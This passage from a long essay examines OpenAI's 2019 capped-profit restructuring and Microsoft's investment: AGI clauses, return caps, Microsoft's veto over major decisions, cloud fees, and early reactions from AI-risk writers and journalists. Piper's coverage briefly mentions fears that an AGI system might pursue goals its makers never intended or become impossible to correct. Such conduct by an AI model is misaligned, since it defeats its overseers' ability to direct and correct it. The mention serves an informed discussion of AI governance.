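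Beyond the boundary, Microsoft would have lost the right to build OpenAI's newest models into its own products. But it also owned part of OpenAI LP, so it would presumably still have received its share of any profits from AGI, up to its cap.

Neither announcement specified who would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. A reader in 2019 could infer that the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board, which controlled the company, but could not confirm it. GeekWire later reported that, under the terms in force before October 2025, Microsoft would have lost access to future models if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI. The original contract may have worded this power differently, because the companies made two further deals, in 2021 and 2023.

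The board would have had considerable room for judgement. The Charter's economic definition of AGI required a system to be highly autonomous. In the July announcement, Brockman instead described a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one person. A system with expert knowledge of fifty sciences that needed a person to set and check each task might meet Brockman's description but fail the Charter's.

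A lot of money could depend on that judgement. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Microsoft earns $2 billion a year in profit from products built on OpenAI's models and would earn $20 billion over the next ten years. The board then declares AGI. Microsoft keeps the models it already has, but competitors overtake them, so its profit falls to $1 billion in the first year and halves every year after that. It earns about $2 billion over the ten years, so the declaration costs it about $18 billion. Microsoft had no such products in 2019, but the more successful the partnership became, the more Microsoft stood to lose from a declaration. The board could use the threat of one in bargaining without ever declaring AGI.

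Microsoft eventually negotiated the power away. GeekWire reports that under the October 2025 agreement, an independent panel has to rule on any declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 whatever the panel decides.

Even under the original terms, the board would have found it hard to declare that OpenAI had built AGI. Brockman wrote that the new Azure platform would "scale to AGI", so the system that Microsoft had no right to sell would have been running on Microsoft's computers. A declaration would have denied that system to OpenAI's supplier of computing power, and OpenAI would have lost licence income and perhaps Microsoft's next investment. A board that believed the mission required more computing power would have had a reason to delay the declaration, even if its members had no financial stake of their own.

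### What Brockman told Fortune

Two days after the announcement, Kahn's *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (2019) reported terms that neither company had announced. Brockman told Kahn by email that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake in OpenAI LP. Microsoft was also entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not yet taken it.

That entitlement was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's March rule, which barred directors with financial stakes from voting on conflicts of interest. A Microsoft executive on the board would probably have had no personal stake but would have worked for a company with one. OpenAI had not said whether its rules covered this case. The executive could not have outvoted the other eight directors but would have heard the board discuss Microsoft's own contracts and, in time, whether OpenAI was close to AGI. Microsoft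 still had no seat in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman without consulting the company.

OpenAI also told Kahn that Microsoft was not part of the first round of investors, whose returns were capped at 100 times their investment. It declined to say what Microsoft's cap was, so outsiders could not tell how much of its future profit OpenAI had promised to its largest investor. On a $1 billion investment, a cap of 10 times would have entitled Microsoft to at most $10 billion, and a cap of 50 times to at most $50 billion. Under the lower cap, any returns above $10 billion would have gone to the nonprofit instead.

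On 14 July 2019, a week before the deal became public, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told colleagues in an email that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies. She apparently meant that Microsoft's maximum payout exceeded what most listed companies are worth. In the email, which GeekWire found among the exhibits, she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Readers of the March announcement who had called the structure limited in name only were guessing from the first-round multiple, but Hood reached much the same view after seeing the terms that applied to Microsoft.

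The 2019 cap is harder to work out from later figures. GeekWire's report of Nadella's testimony describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, about seven times the money. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls the figure a target. The $92 billion covered all three of Microsoft's investments, so it does not reveal the 2019 multiple. A footnote to the memo mentioned an increase of 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would roughly double the limit in four years, so it would reduce a patient investor's return much less.

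### The option to refuse

Kahn put it to Brockman that OpenAI had promised to keep powerful AI out of corporate hands and was now offering it to one of the world's largest corporations. Brockman saw no contradiction, replying that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". He said it would license some technology to pay for building AGI, but if a licence conflicted with the mission, "we won't do it".

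Brockman's argument is strongest for a single dangerous model. OpenAI had withheld the full version of GPT-2 that February. If it built a model it considered more harmful, then by his account it could withhold that from Microsoft too without breaking the contract. This is a real protection that a supplier who had promised to deliver everything it made would not have.

The option to refuse licences gives much less protection against gradual commercial pressure. OpenAI had chosen to cover its computing costs through licensing. It could turn down one licence and rely on income from the others, but if it refused them all it would need another source of income, and the nearest alternative was the product business it had said it wanted to avoid. OpenAI could therefore have refused licences only rarely, which would not have kept it independent for long.

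Later evidence also doesn't fully fit Brockman's description. GeekWire reports that Microsoft's first billion dollars bought, among other things, a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. Nadella testified that, over the three deals, Microsoft obtained an "exclusive" licence, although OpenAI kept the right to commercialise its own work. Either the option was narrower in 2019 than Brockman suggested, or OpenAI traded it away in stages, perhaps beginning with the exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3 in September 2020. The second explanation fits Nadella's account of a relationship that deepened with each deal. In 2019 critics could doubt that OpenAI would use its option, but they had no evidence that it was already weaker than Brockman suggested.

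### Money that returned as cloud fees

Kahn wrote that some of Microsoft's $1 billion might return to the company as cloud purchases. The Financial Times expected OpenAI to pay much of the money back for access to Microsoft's systems. The Irish Times carried that report as *Microsoft invests $1bn in effort to replicate human brain* (2019).

In an example with invented figures, Microsoft invests $1 billion, and OpenAI spends $700 million of it on Azure. Providing that service costs Microsoft $500 million in chips, electricity and staff. Microsoft has paid out $1.5 billion and received $700 million, so its stake in OpenAI LP has cost it $800 million. It has also gained $700 million in cloud sales and a well-known customer, at a time when Azure was trying to catch up with Amazon. OpenAI still gets what it wanted, since it was raising the money largely to buy computing power.

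The investment took computing capacity as well as money, since every chip OpenAI used was unavailable to Microsoft's own AI teams. According to GeekWire's account of his testimony, Nadella called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI.

The cap also did not apply to cloud fees. It limited what OpenAI LP could pay Microsoft as an investor, but Azure fees were payments to a supplier. OpenAI owed them whether or not it made a profit, and had to pay them before any surplus could reach the nonprofit. In her July email, Hood wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure revenue than from any capped return. According to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*, the Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified that by March 2025 OpenAI had brought Microsoft almost $9.5 billion in revenue.

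Critics could have concluded this in 2019 without Hood's email. OpenAI had publicly said that it capped investors' returns, that Microsoft was an investor and that Microsoft would be its only cloud provider. These facts implied that the cap would limit Microsoft's return on its investment but not its income from selling OpenAI cloud services, which would grow with every larger model.

The exclusive contract also made OpenAI dependent on Microsoft for computing power. In the previous three years, OpenAI had moved from Amazon to Microsoft and then taken its largest project to Google, and Altman had been able to use one supplier's offer to bargain with another. Under the new contract, engineers would also adapt OpenAI's software to machines designed for Azure, so leaving would become slower and more expensive over time. If Microsoft delivered a new supercomputer late, OpenAI's research would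 be delayed. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor and its preferred route to paying customers, so a dispute over computing, investment or sales could affect the other two.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, acknowledged the dependence in early 2026, writing that the company had relied on a single provider three years earlier and that using several gave it resilience. Nadella stressed that Microsoft had also taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", because it was leaving much of its core AI development to another company. That was a reasonable claim by 2023, but in 2019 OpenAI was far more dependent on Microsoft than Microsoft was on OpenAI. If the partnership had failed, Microsoft would have lost about 1 per cent of its cash, while OpenAI would have needed both a new investor and a new supplier.

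### Why Microsoft wanted the deal

The investment puzzled some people at the time. Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, told Kahn that Microsoft already had one of the world's most respected private research institutions. In public, the companies attributed the deal to their shared values. Nadella said they wanted to "democratize AI" while keeping safety "front and center".

A less lofty reason emerged almost five years later, when an email from Scott to Nadella and Bill Gates became public on 30 April 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google, as Quartz reported that week. Confino (2024) called it an anxious message about Microsoft falling behind. In the email, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, dated 12 June 2019, Scott (2019) admitted that he had been dismissive while OpenAI and Google's laboratories were competing to produce "the most impressive game-playing stunt".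 He changed his mind when they used the infrastructure they had built for games to train language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. He became "very, very worried" as he looked into the gap between Microsoft and Google.

Scott's main example was BERT, a language model that Google had published in 2018. Microsoft had Google's design to work from, but its infrastructure was so poor that training the large version, which had 340 million parameters, or weights, took about six months. Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft began, so by the time Microsoft had a working copy, Google had spent a year putting the model into products and moving on to larger ones. Scott saw the results in Google's search answers and in Gmail's automatic completion of sentences, which he called "scarily good". He thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine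 learning.

Nadella replied the same day, copying in Hood, that the email explained "why I want us to do this". Most of the email's four pages are redacted, so it doesn't prove that Scott gave no thought to safety. But it is good evidence that Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI partly as a way to catch Google. OpenAI's Charter had warned of a competitive race without time for precautions, and five weeks after the email OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft, which believed it was losing a race with Google. A critic in 2019 might have suspected that Microsoft wanted to catch Google, since the two companies were obvious rivals, but could not have documented it.

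Nadella said in a deposition that Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. He said he and Scott chose OpenAI instead because they thought its work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. At the trial, Nadella said the partnership had always had commercial goals, and he did not claim any charitable purpose.

Scott had also anticipated a complaint that others would make years later. When he heard in March 2018 that OpenAI was planning a commercial arm, he asked colleagues whether its big donors knew. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

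### The approval rights

The term that most affected the nonprofit's control gave Microsoft the right to approve what the contract called "Major Decisions". According to GeekWire, these included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 described the term, which did not become public until early 2026. Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits to support his case, so the record is incomplete. But OpenAI wrote the memo, and Wetter, testifying for the other side, agreed that Microsoft had these rights and that they covered the later conversion into a public benefit corporation.

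The rights worked through a vote of the limited partners, weighted by how much money each had contributed. A major decision needed a majority, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent of the money, so none could pass without its approval. If its full $1 billion counted towards that share, the other limited partners had together contributed about $176 million and would have needed to add more than $820 million to outvote it. Microsoft also had an option to invest a second billion.

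This is consistent with Brockman's statement that Microsoft did not own a majority of OpenAI LP. Employees and the nonprofit also owned shares in the company, but the vote on major decisions counted only money that limited partners had contributed. Brockman's statement was accurate, but Microsoft could still block the board.

Large investors often ask for vetoes of this kind to stop a company's managers from dissolving it or selling it cheaply to a friend. Microsoft could not use its veto to appoint a chief executive, choose what OpenAI researched or force it to pay out profits. Wetter said Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on the board, and the nonprofit continued to run the company from day to day.

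However, the veto apparently covered a merger with a safety-conscious rival, the decision for which OpenAI said it had designed the company. In March OpenAI had said it was willing to make such a merger at its investors' expense, but from July it apparently needed the consent of Microsoft, the investor with the most to lose. The board could still have kept the Charter's promise in other ways, such as halting a project or lending researchers to the rival. It might also have argued that Microsoft had to agree to a merger because every investor had accepted the duty to the Charter. But Microsoft could have disputed whether the rival was really safer or really close to AGI, and the Charter left both questions open.

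Musk's lawsuit failed in May 2026 because he had filed it too late. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that the 2019 company and Microsoft's investment were always public knowledge, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. The investment, the exclusive cloud contract and the unused board seat were indeed public. But someone who had read all the announcements and interviews in July 2019 would still have believed that the board could merge OpenAI with a safer rival over its investors' objections.

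## What AI-risk writers said in 2019 and 2020

AI-risk writers judged OpenAI LP and the Microsoft deal from announcements and a few interviews, and they wrote little about either before the end of 2020. Most of what they wrote was a paragraph or two in a newsletter or a forum thread. The longest description of how people reacted to the news comes from Irpan, who thought AGI was too far off for most safety research to be worth his time. He wrote it on 12 March 2019, the day after OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, but did not share it widely because "lots of people were yelling" and he wanted to stay out of it. He published it in 2020, when he suspected that nobody cared about the debate any more.

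### Irpan's two camps

Irpan sorted the reactions he saw into two camps. The angrier camp felt betrayed because its members had valued OpenAI for standing apart from the incentives of profit-making companies, and the world now had one fewer nonprofit laboratory. They asked what still distinguished OpenAI from any start-up chasing quick money, and what would stop it from changing its structure again. They also wondered whether directors with financial stakes might use their wealth to take over the board's decisions. Irpan said their underlying fear was about culture, which "bleeds organically" rather than dying overnight, so the first step might look harmless.

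The other camp thought the change made sense. Most of its members thought AGI had a serious chance, something like 5 per cent or more, of arriving soon. They saw a for-profit company as a necessary evil, because without the capital OpenAI would have no credible chance of building AGI and no influence on government policy about it. Irpan noticed that people's opinions of this argument correlated closely with how much they thought others should care about AI safety.

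On this account, the people who expected AGI soon were the most willing to accept the investors. In March 2019, the complaint that profit would corrupt OpenAI came mainly from machine-learning researchers who thought AGI was far off. AI-risk critics adopted it later.

The two camps had already quarrelled a month earlier over GPT-2. Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to hold back the model and accused it of exaggerating the importance of its work to get attention. Irpan thought the attacks on OpenAI LP continued that quarrel. These critics saw the new company as another case of OpenAI using up researchers' goodwill "to funnel money into GPUs". AI-risk writers had wanted OpenAI to publish less, so they tended to see the GPT-2 decision as a sign of care. Both sides therefore had a settled view of OpenAI's honesty before it announced the new company in March and asked them to trust its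 board.

Irpan did not blame those who distrusted OpenAI. He wrote that nobody is obliged to believe a company, and he assumed that people who had worked in the field longer had seen other firms mislead investors about what they could build. From the outside, OpenAI did not look very different from those firms.

He himself was mildly accepting of the restructuring. He trusted a company that already had an AGI safety team, and he thought for-profit companies could take existential threats seriously because "You can't make money if you're dead." In a note added for publication, he conceded that coordination gets much harder once profits are involved. He expected that if AGI came soon, OpenAI would have needed the money, and if it did not, the investors would lose theirs and some interesting research would get done. He did not mention that OpenAI might earn a great deal from products that fell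 short of AGI, which is when investors would have the most reason to press for more of them. Four months later, OpenAI agreed to license its pre-AGI technology to Microsoft.

Irpan recorded his own impressions after a day, and he neither named nor counted the people in each camp. He had also seen current and former employees tweet cautious support for the restructuring, but warned of "obvious sampling biases" there.

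Critics from outside AI-risk circles fit his description of the distrustful camp, though not all of them felt betrayed. Recht, the Berkeley professor whom Kahn interviewed after the Microsoft deal, said that anyone who had believed Musk and Altman were founding a nonprofit for the good of mankind had been fooling themselves. He called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project". His criticism is harsher than anything AI-risk writers published about the deal that summer, but he was objecting to the founders' motives, and his objection would apply equally if AGI were impossible. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Human Centered Open AI Gives Up Nonprofit Status* (2019) likewise accused OpenAI of having "switched sectors willy-nilly".

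*Microsoft's $1B OpenAI investment, Lyft's dataset*, from the machine-learning newsletter Dynamically Typed, pointed out that while the terms of the investment stayed secret, nobody could tell how far OpenAI's mission would give way to "productization". It then asked readers whether such a shift would necessarily be bad.

### Newsletters and forums in 2019

Many AI-risk writers publish on LessWrong, a forum that developed around discussions of human reasoning and its errors. Someone posted three paragraphs of the March announcement there as *[Link] OpenAI LP*, and the post received no comments.

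The researcher Rohin Shah ran the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new work on AI safety for specialists. Richard Ngo, a contributor, covered OpenAI LP in an issue that probably dates from spring 2019. He did not find the change particularly surprising, given the cost of salaries and computing. He also thought a return of 100 times over decades was "not actually that high" for an investment in a start-up.

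Arithmetic supports Ngo's point about decades. A return of 100 times the original investment works out to about 151 per cent a year over 5 years, 26 per cent over 20 years and 17 per cent over 30 years. Start-up investors also lose money on most of their investments. If one in ten returns 100 times the money after 20 years and the other nine return nothing, the portfolio grows tenfold, or about 12 per cent a year. So the cap looks generous for a company that succeeds quickly and fairly ordinary for one that takes 20 or 30 years. Ngo did not discuss how investors might affect OpenAI in the meantime.

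The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, had some of the field's most pessimistic researchers. MIRI's *August 2019 Newsletter* (2019) listed the Microsoft investment among other news and quoted, without evaluating it, a sentence from Microsoft's press release about accelerating breakthroughs and powering OpenAI's efforts to create AGI. Some readers would have found the word "accelerate" alarming by itself. But the newsletter is a poor guide to what MIRI's researchers believed, and they may have said more elsewhere.

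Kelsey Piper (2019) covered the deal for the news site Vox on the day it was announced, in *Microsoft wants to build artificial general intelligence*. She explained that some people feared an AGI system might pursue a goal its makers had not intended, or be impossible to correct once it was running. They also feared that a small group might use it to harm others, or that it might simply make the rich richer. Piper thought Microsoft's money could push AI development forward, but that AGI would go well only if investors put safety first, even when doing so delayed products.

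This was a warning about commercial capture, made at the time of the investment, but Piper stated a condition for Microsoft to meet and did not accuse it of failing to. She could not have known how much depended on Microsoft's willingness, because its right to block a merger with a safer rival was still secret.

The most plainly stated early worry appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and counts AI risk among its priorities. *Microsoft invests 1b$ in OpenAI* (EdoArad, 2019) linked to the news, and two people replied.

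One commenter, jpaddison, guessed that Microsoft would get much of its billion back in Azure purchases, along with "currently murky benefits" from early access to the technology, and doubted that it wanted much financial return from the shares. Hood's private email from eight days earlier shows that this was a good guess. jpaddison also wrote that OpenAI was "trying to give the appearance" that the nonprofit board was still the important one and that the focus was still on AGI and safety. The wording suggests doubt, but jpaddison did not say that the appearance was false.

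The other, atlasunshrugged, was "certainly concerned" about whether OpenAI would still devote as many resources to safety, and expected it to concentrate much more on commercial applications. They added that this was fair to shareholders and probably correct, because shareholders had invested for a return, unlike donors to a specific mission. Under OpenAI's paperwork, however, every investor had agreed to put the Charter ahead of profit. The commenter either did not know about this or did not expect it to matter much. The worry would apply even if shareholders had no legal claim, because a company that needs more money has to please its investors.

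They had also been reading Brockman's answers on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, where he said that OpenAI might keep more of its technology private or reserve it for commercial use, and gave only "a very soft maybe" on publishing it eventually. In 2015, Alexander would have welcomed an OpenAI that published less. By July 2019, OpenAI could have commercial as well as safety reasons to withhold a model, and outsiders could not easily tell which applied. Withholding research for either reason avoids helping a careless rival, but a company that does so to protect its sales has less reason to let outside researchers examine the results for safety.

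### The LessWrong thread of August 2020

In August 2020 a LessWrong user asked whether OpenAI was increasing existential risks from AI, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. Friends had been asking him this after the release of GPT-3, because OpenAI seemed to invest so much in making its systems more capable. He had found only one earlier post about it, from three years before, and wondered whether this was "a debate we failed to have".

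Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, answered with harsh criticism of OpenAI's main activity but praise for its new structure. He thought the obvious reason to expect OpenAI to do harm overall was that it seemed to be trying to reach AGI as fast as possible, by a different route from competitors such as Google's laboratory DeepMind. A second laboratory following the same plan as the first adds fairly little to the chance that somebody succeeds early, because the plan either works or does not. But if two laboratories follow independent plans that each have a 10 per cent chance of producing AGI by a certain date, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19 per cent, and the world has less time to learn how to control AGI.

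Pace also expected to disagree substantially with OpenAI's leaders about what makes AI hard to control, and said this alone was enough to make him feel "doomy about humanity's prospects". But he was impressed by how OpenAI released its models and by its work to become a capped-profit company. He thought both actions went against its short-term interests for humanity's benefit, and each had substantially changed his opinion. He did not consider his overall view very robust.

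The capped-profit step therefore counted in OpenAI's favour with Pace, who was otherwise a serious critic. His reasoning is sound about what the founders intended when they designed the company, because one that only wanted money would have had no reason to limit what it could pay investors. But it is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would behave once investors had put in billions, and no evidence of whether the structure would last.

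A second answer came from Vaniver, who had worked at MIRI and knew some people at OpenAI. Vaniver thought OpenAI had improved in several ways. The "Open" in its name was no longer really appropriate, which seemed "good instead of bad", and OpenAI now talked about spreading the benefits of AI widely rather than access to it. Vaniver thought OpenAI had largely answered the 2015 objection to wide access. Vaniver also estimated that a larger share of its technical staff worked on risk than at DeepMind, though a smaller share than at MIRI, but did not know whether the share was large enough.

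Vaniver judged OpenAI mainly by its effect on the people it hired. Vaniver thought it could give more computing power to researchers with good aims, but also to those with bad aims, who might have found it elsewhere. It could steer people who simply liked hard technical problems towards harmless ones, and delay the release of their models when necessary. Researchers who pick up their opinions from colleagues might learn to take AI risk seriously there. Vaniver advised people who cared about safety to consider working at OpenAI.

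Another contributor thought OpenAI was certainly reducing the danger of massive misuse, because its existence made it more likely that a capped-profit company, rather than one with no cap, would build transformative AI first. The same person worried that OpenAI was accelerating AI capabilities for everyone and spreading awareness of them.

Another writer defended OpenAI's habit of scaling up existing methods. If existing designs and a few billion dollars were enough to build a dangerous system, the writer argued, the danger was already there, and it was better to explore it at small scale first, like refining uranium in tiny quantities. Otherwise researchers might solve all the hard problems before anyone had tried the large versions, and the last step to superhuman AI would then be trivial. This reasoning supports spending heavily on computing early, and therefore supports the kind of company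 that could raise the money. It depends on people using the extra warning to prepare, and on the demonstrations not attracting so many competitors that the warning period disappears.

### Were the safeguards adequate?

The most detailed early debate about the structure itself was in another LessWrong discussion, probably also in 2020. One commenter suspected that the new company was meant to monetise recent advances, and found OpenAI's statements about safety not "that encouraging". A defender of OpenAI replied that the change was moderately encouraging, because building AGI might depend more on assembling a coalition with massive resources than on "a flash of insight in a basement". If so, the defender argued, being able to gain resources without compromising safety was a central part of safety, and OpenAI had now managed two such transitions well.

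A third participant objected that economic incentives seem "dangerous by default". The defender agreed, but thought the safeguards were "basically adequate" to overcome them, and had spent an hour trying to think of improvements to the structure without finding any. The defender also argued that OpenAI might have become an ordinary for-profit company before March 2019, and that the partnership made this worse outcome less likely.

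The defender then gave two reasons for worrying less about profit in general. The first was that an AI catastrophe would kill its makers too, like an atomic bomb that ignites the atmosphere, whereas a cigarette company can prosper while its customers get cancer. The defender wrote that even in wartime people would abandon a plan with a serious chance of destroying humanity, so the greater danger was psychological pressure to believe the plan was safe. The second reason, which the defender called weak, was that profit might push OpenAI away from AGI and towards narrow services, which the researcher Eric Drexler had argued were more useful commercially.

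Irpan had used the same idea when he wrote that dead people cannot make money. The idea holds for large, obvious risks. The third participant replied that there might be no "fire alarm", meaning no clear signal that the danger has arrived. Economic incentives could then push a company slightly further at each step, while everything still looked fine, until it had built transformative AI in a terrible way. Research on profitable systems might also bring AGI closer by accident.

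The bomb comparison has another weakness, which nobody in the exchange raised. Suppose a company's owners believe that launching a system early carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, themselves included. Some of them might accept that risk for a fortune, much as people accept dangerous jobs for higher pay. Everyone else would face the same risk without getting the fortune. Although the owners would die too, they would be weighing only their own lives against their profits.

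When asked whether the capped returns were what made the arrangement safe, the defender ranked them fairly low. The defender put the most weight on the nonprofit board's control over decisions and, implicitly, on the fact that investors did not choose its members. This was a better reading of the structure than that of the many people who argued about the 100x figure, because the board could stop a project, while the cap only limited payouts.

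Given what OpenAI had announced, the defender had good reason to trust the board, but there was already some reason to doubt it. Microsoft's right to a board seat, which it had not used, had been public since July 2019 and was an exception to the principle the defender valued most. Microsoft's right to approve major decisions was a larger exception, but no one could have discovered it by spending an hour looking for flaws in the published structure.

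### A tally of the early reactions

The table lists the texts in which AI-risk writers discussed OpenAI LP, the Microsoft deal or OpenAI's overall effect on risk. It also includes Irpan's outside view for comparison. "Race" covers the complaint that OpenAI was bringing AGI closer, even if the writer didn't describe a competition.

| Writer | Date | View of OpenAI or the change | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
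| Irpan | 12 March 2019, published 2020 | Mild acceptance | None of his own |
| Ngo, Alignment Newsletter | Probably spring 2019 | Unsurprising; the cap is not very high | None |
| Piper | 22 July 2019 | Good only if investors put safety first | Capture, as a condition |
| jpaddison | 22 July 2019 | OpenAI wants the board to appear in charge | Capture, as a hint |
| atlasunshrugged | 23 July 2019 | Safety may get fewer resources | Capture |
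| MIRI | 6 August 2019 | Reports the deal | None |
| Pace | August 2020 | Impressed by the capped-profit step | Race |
| Vaniver | August 2020 | OpenAI has improved by becoming less open | None |
| Another answer in the same thread | August 2020 | A capped-profit leader reduces misuse | Race, partly openness |
| LessWrong commenter | Probably 2020 | The aim is to monetise research | Capture |
| Defender in the same exchange | Probably 2020 | Safeguards "basically adequate" | None |
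| Third participant | Probably 2020 | Incentives "dangerous by default" | Capture |

Leaving Irpan aside, five of the eleven texts raise concerns about capture, two raise concerns about a race, and four raise no objection. Only part of one text concerns openness, the main complaint of 2015. AI-risk writers were thus concerned about capture as soon as Microsoft invested. But none of the five who raised it called the deal a betrayal, and the one who wrote most plainly about safety resources thought a commercial focus was reasonable.

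This tally can show that somebody held an opinion by a certain date, but not how common the opinion was. It covers only eleven short texts, mostly from two forums, by people who chose to post, and the same person may have written more than one of the anonymous comments. It leaves out people who disliked the deal but said so on Twitter or in private, or said nothing, and there may be hostile posts elsewhere. The sharper public attacks of 2020 came from Musk and the journalist Karen Hao, outside these forums.

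### Why so little public criticism

OpenAI had recently handled publication the way AI-risk writers wanted. When Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, tried to reproduce GPT-2 and planned to release the result, staff from OpenAI and MIRI together helped persuade him not to release it. MIRI's *July 2019 Newsletter* (2019) described this three days before the Microsoft announcement, and praised OpenAI's "careful discussion" for prompting researchers to reconsider their publishing habits. People who had just worked with OpenAI against a risky release unsurprisingly did not immediately treat its new investor as a threat.

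They also trusted its safety researchers. Pace was grateful that OpenAI gave support and engineers to people such as Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, and thought they would probably have had less elsewhere. Irpan, who cared less about the subject, said he trusted the company because of its safety team. Any capital OpenAI needed to stay at the front of the field would also pay for some of the best-known safety work, so opposing the funding partly meant opposing that work.

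AI-risk writers also had personal and professional ties to OpenAI. Karnofsky sat on its board, and the foundation that funded much AI-risk research had also given money to OpenAI. On the day OpenAI released GPT-2, three members of its policy team recorded an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on high-impact careers. *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope* included a discussion of how OpenAI could make things worse. So the question was not taboo, but people who worried about OpenAI often discussed it with OpenAI's staff, in a friendly setting. Some of them might have hoped to work there, as Vaniver advised.

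Vaniver's answer is the best explanation from the time of why people held back. Someone who thinks OpenAI makes humanity less safe may want to change its behaviour more than to win an argument, and a public attack can make its leaders harder to persuade. The people who know most about OpenAI usually have the closest ties to it, and Vaniver thought these ties probably made them guarded in public. It is also easier to name three OpenAI researchers who reduce the risk than three who increase it, because accusing people has social consequences. Vaniver also mentioned the researchers' personal safety.

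Some of the restraint came from uncertainty. Vaniver imagined a world in which DeepMind would have failed to make AI beneficial, but its existence led to the founding of OpenAI, which succeeded. DeepMind's direct effect on risk would then be bad but its total effect good. Since nobody can observe such alternatives, Vaniver preferred judging narrow questions, such as whether widespread access to AI is dangerous, to judging whole organisations.

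This explanation accounts for silence better than for praise. Pace told readers that OpenAI might well do more harm than good, so he was evidently willing to criticise it, and the simplest reading of his compliment to the capped-profit structure is that he meant it. The empty link post and MIRI's neutral sentence are harder to interpret, because a contented, cautious or uninterested writer would have written the same thing.

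Some people also thought the debate had already happened. One reply in the August 2020 thread said LessWrong had mostly had a good discussion when OpenAI launched, thanks to Alexander and Hoffman. But both wrote before 2019, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and their complaint was that it published too much. They could not have assessed the profit cap, the general partner or Microsoft's role as both investor and only cloud supplier.

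The movement's regular assessments of AI safety organisations also had little reason to discuss corporate control. The pseudonymous Larks wrote *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* to help potential donors, and compared the task to that of a securities analyst. Whatever donors thought of OpenAI's board, their next dollar was unlikely to do the most good there, because OpenAI had a new billion dollars from Microsoft.

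The people who could have asked better questions worked at OpenAI. Irpan gathered from employees' tweets that they had discussed the restructuring at length, but only their cautious support was public. Amodei's ranked list of safety demands did not become public until 2026.

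## The charge of commercial capture

For an article published in February 2020, Karen Hao, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, spent three days at OpenAI's office and interviewed nearly three dozen people, including current and former employees, collaborators and outside experts. That week, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) reported her main finding, a "misalignment" between what OpenAI professed in public and what it did "behind closed doors". Hao thought competition and the pressure to raise money had eroded its founding ideals. Slashdot's *The Messy, Secretive Reality Behind OpenAI's Bid To Save the World* (2020) reprinted a passage in which she drew on employees' accounts to call OpenAI "obsessed with maintaining secrecy", protecting its image and keeping its staff loyal.

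Hao's explanation for OpenAI's troubles was that the need for money had changed how the laboratory behaved, which is also the core of the AI-risk critics' charge of commercial capture. Catastrophe was not the main worry in her account, however. Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism* lists the troubles she described as the lure of profit, a lack of transparency and a lack of diversity.

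Her evidence that OpenAI had a secretive culture is stronger than her evidence of what caused it. Many people described the secrecy to her. Investors may have increased it, but they did not start it, because OpenAI had reasons for secrecy before it had investors. Sutskever had defended withholding the science in an early email, and OpenAI had announced in its 2018 Charter that it would publish less.

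OpenAI's response to the article did little to rebut it. According to The Nation (2025), the company refused to speak to Hao for three years. When she later worked on her book *Empire of AI*, its communications team withdrew an invitation to interview employees at its headquarters.

### The argument and its five steps

An organisation suffers commercial capture when its decisions serve its funders, suppliers or shareholders against its stated mission, even if nobody orders it to make them. The argument about OpenAI is that it needs capital to buy computing power, investors expect a return on that capital, and the company needs products to generate the return. According to this argument, the products then shape research priorities, and employees who hold equity come to share the investors' interest. Several of the early commenters on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum had stated parts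 of this argument.

A chain like this can seem more likely than it is. If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous one had, the whole chain would have only a 33 per cent chance. The 2019 safeguards also affected some steps much more than others.

| Step | What the 2019 arrangements did about it | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needs capital | Let OpenAI raise money from investors | Dependence on whoever supplied the next round |
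| Capital expects a return | Capped returns and warned investors that there might be none | Returns below the cap, and Microsoft's uncapped cloud fees |
| Returns need products | Put OpenAI under no obligation to make a profit or grant a particular licence | No other planned income on the scale it needed |
| Products shape research | Put the Charter before profit and left the board to enforce it | How to divide staff and chips between products and safety |
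| Staff come to share investors' interests | Capped employees' returns and had them accept the Charter's priority | No limit on how many employees could hold equity |

### From computing power to a product

OpenAI's own history supports the first step. OpenAI dates its realisation that it would need billions of dollars for computing to early 2017. But its largest model of 2020 did not cost anything like that to train. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations needed for training as

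6 × parameters × tokens,

which gives about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3. A chip that performed 30 trillion useful calculations a second would need roughly 330 years to do them, so a thousand such chips would need four months. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, the bill would be about $6 million.

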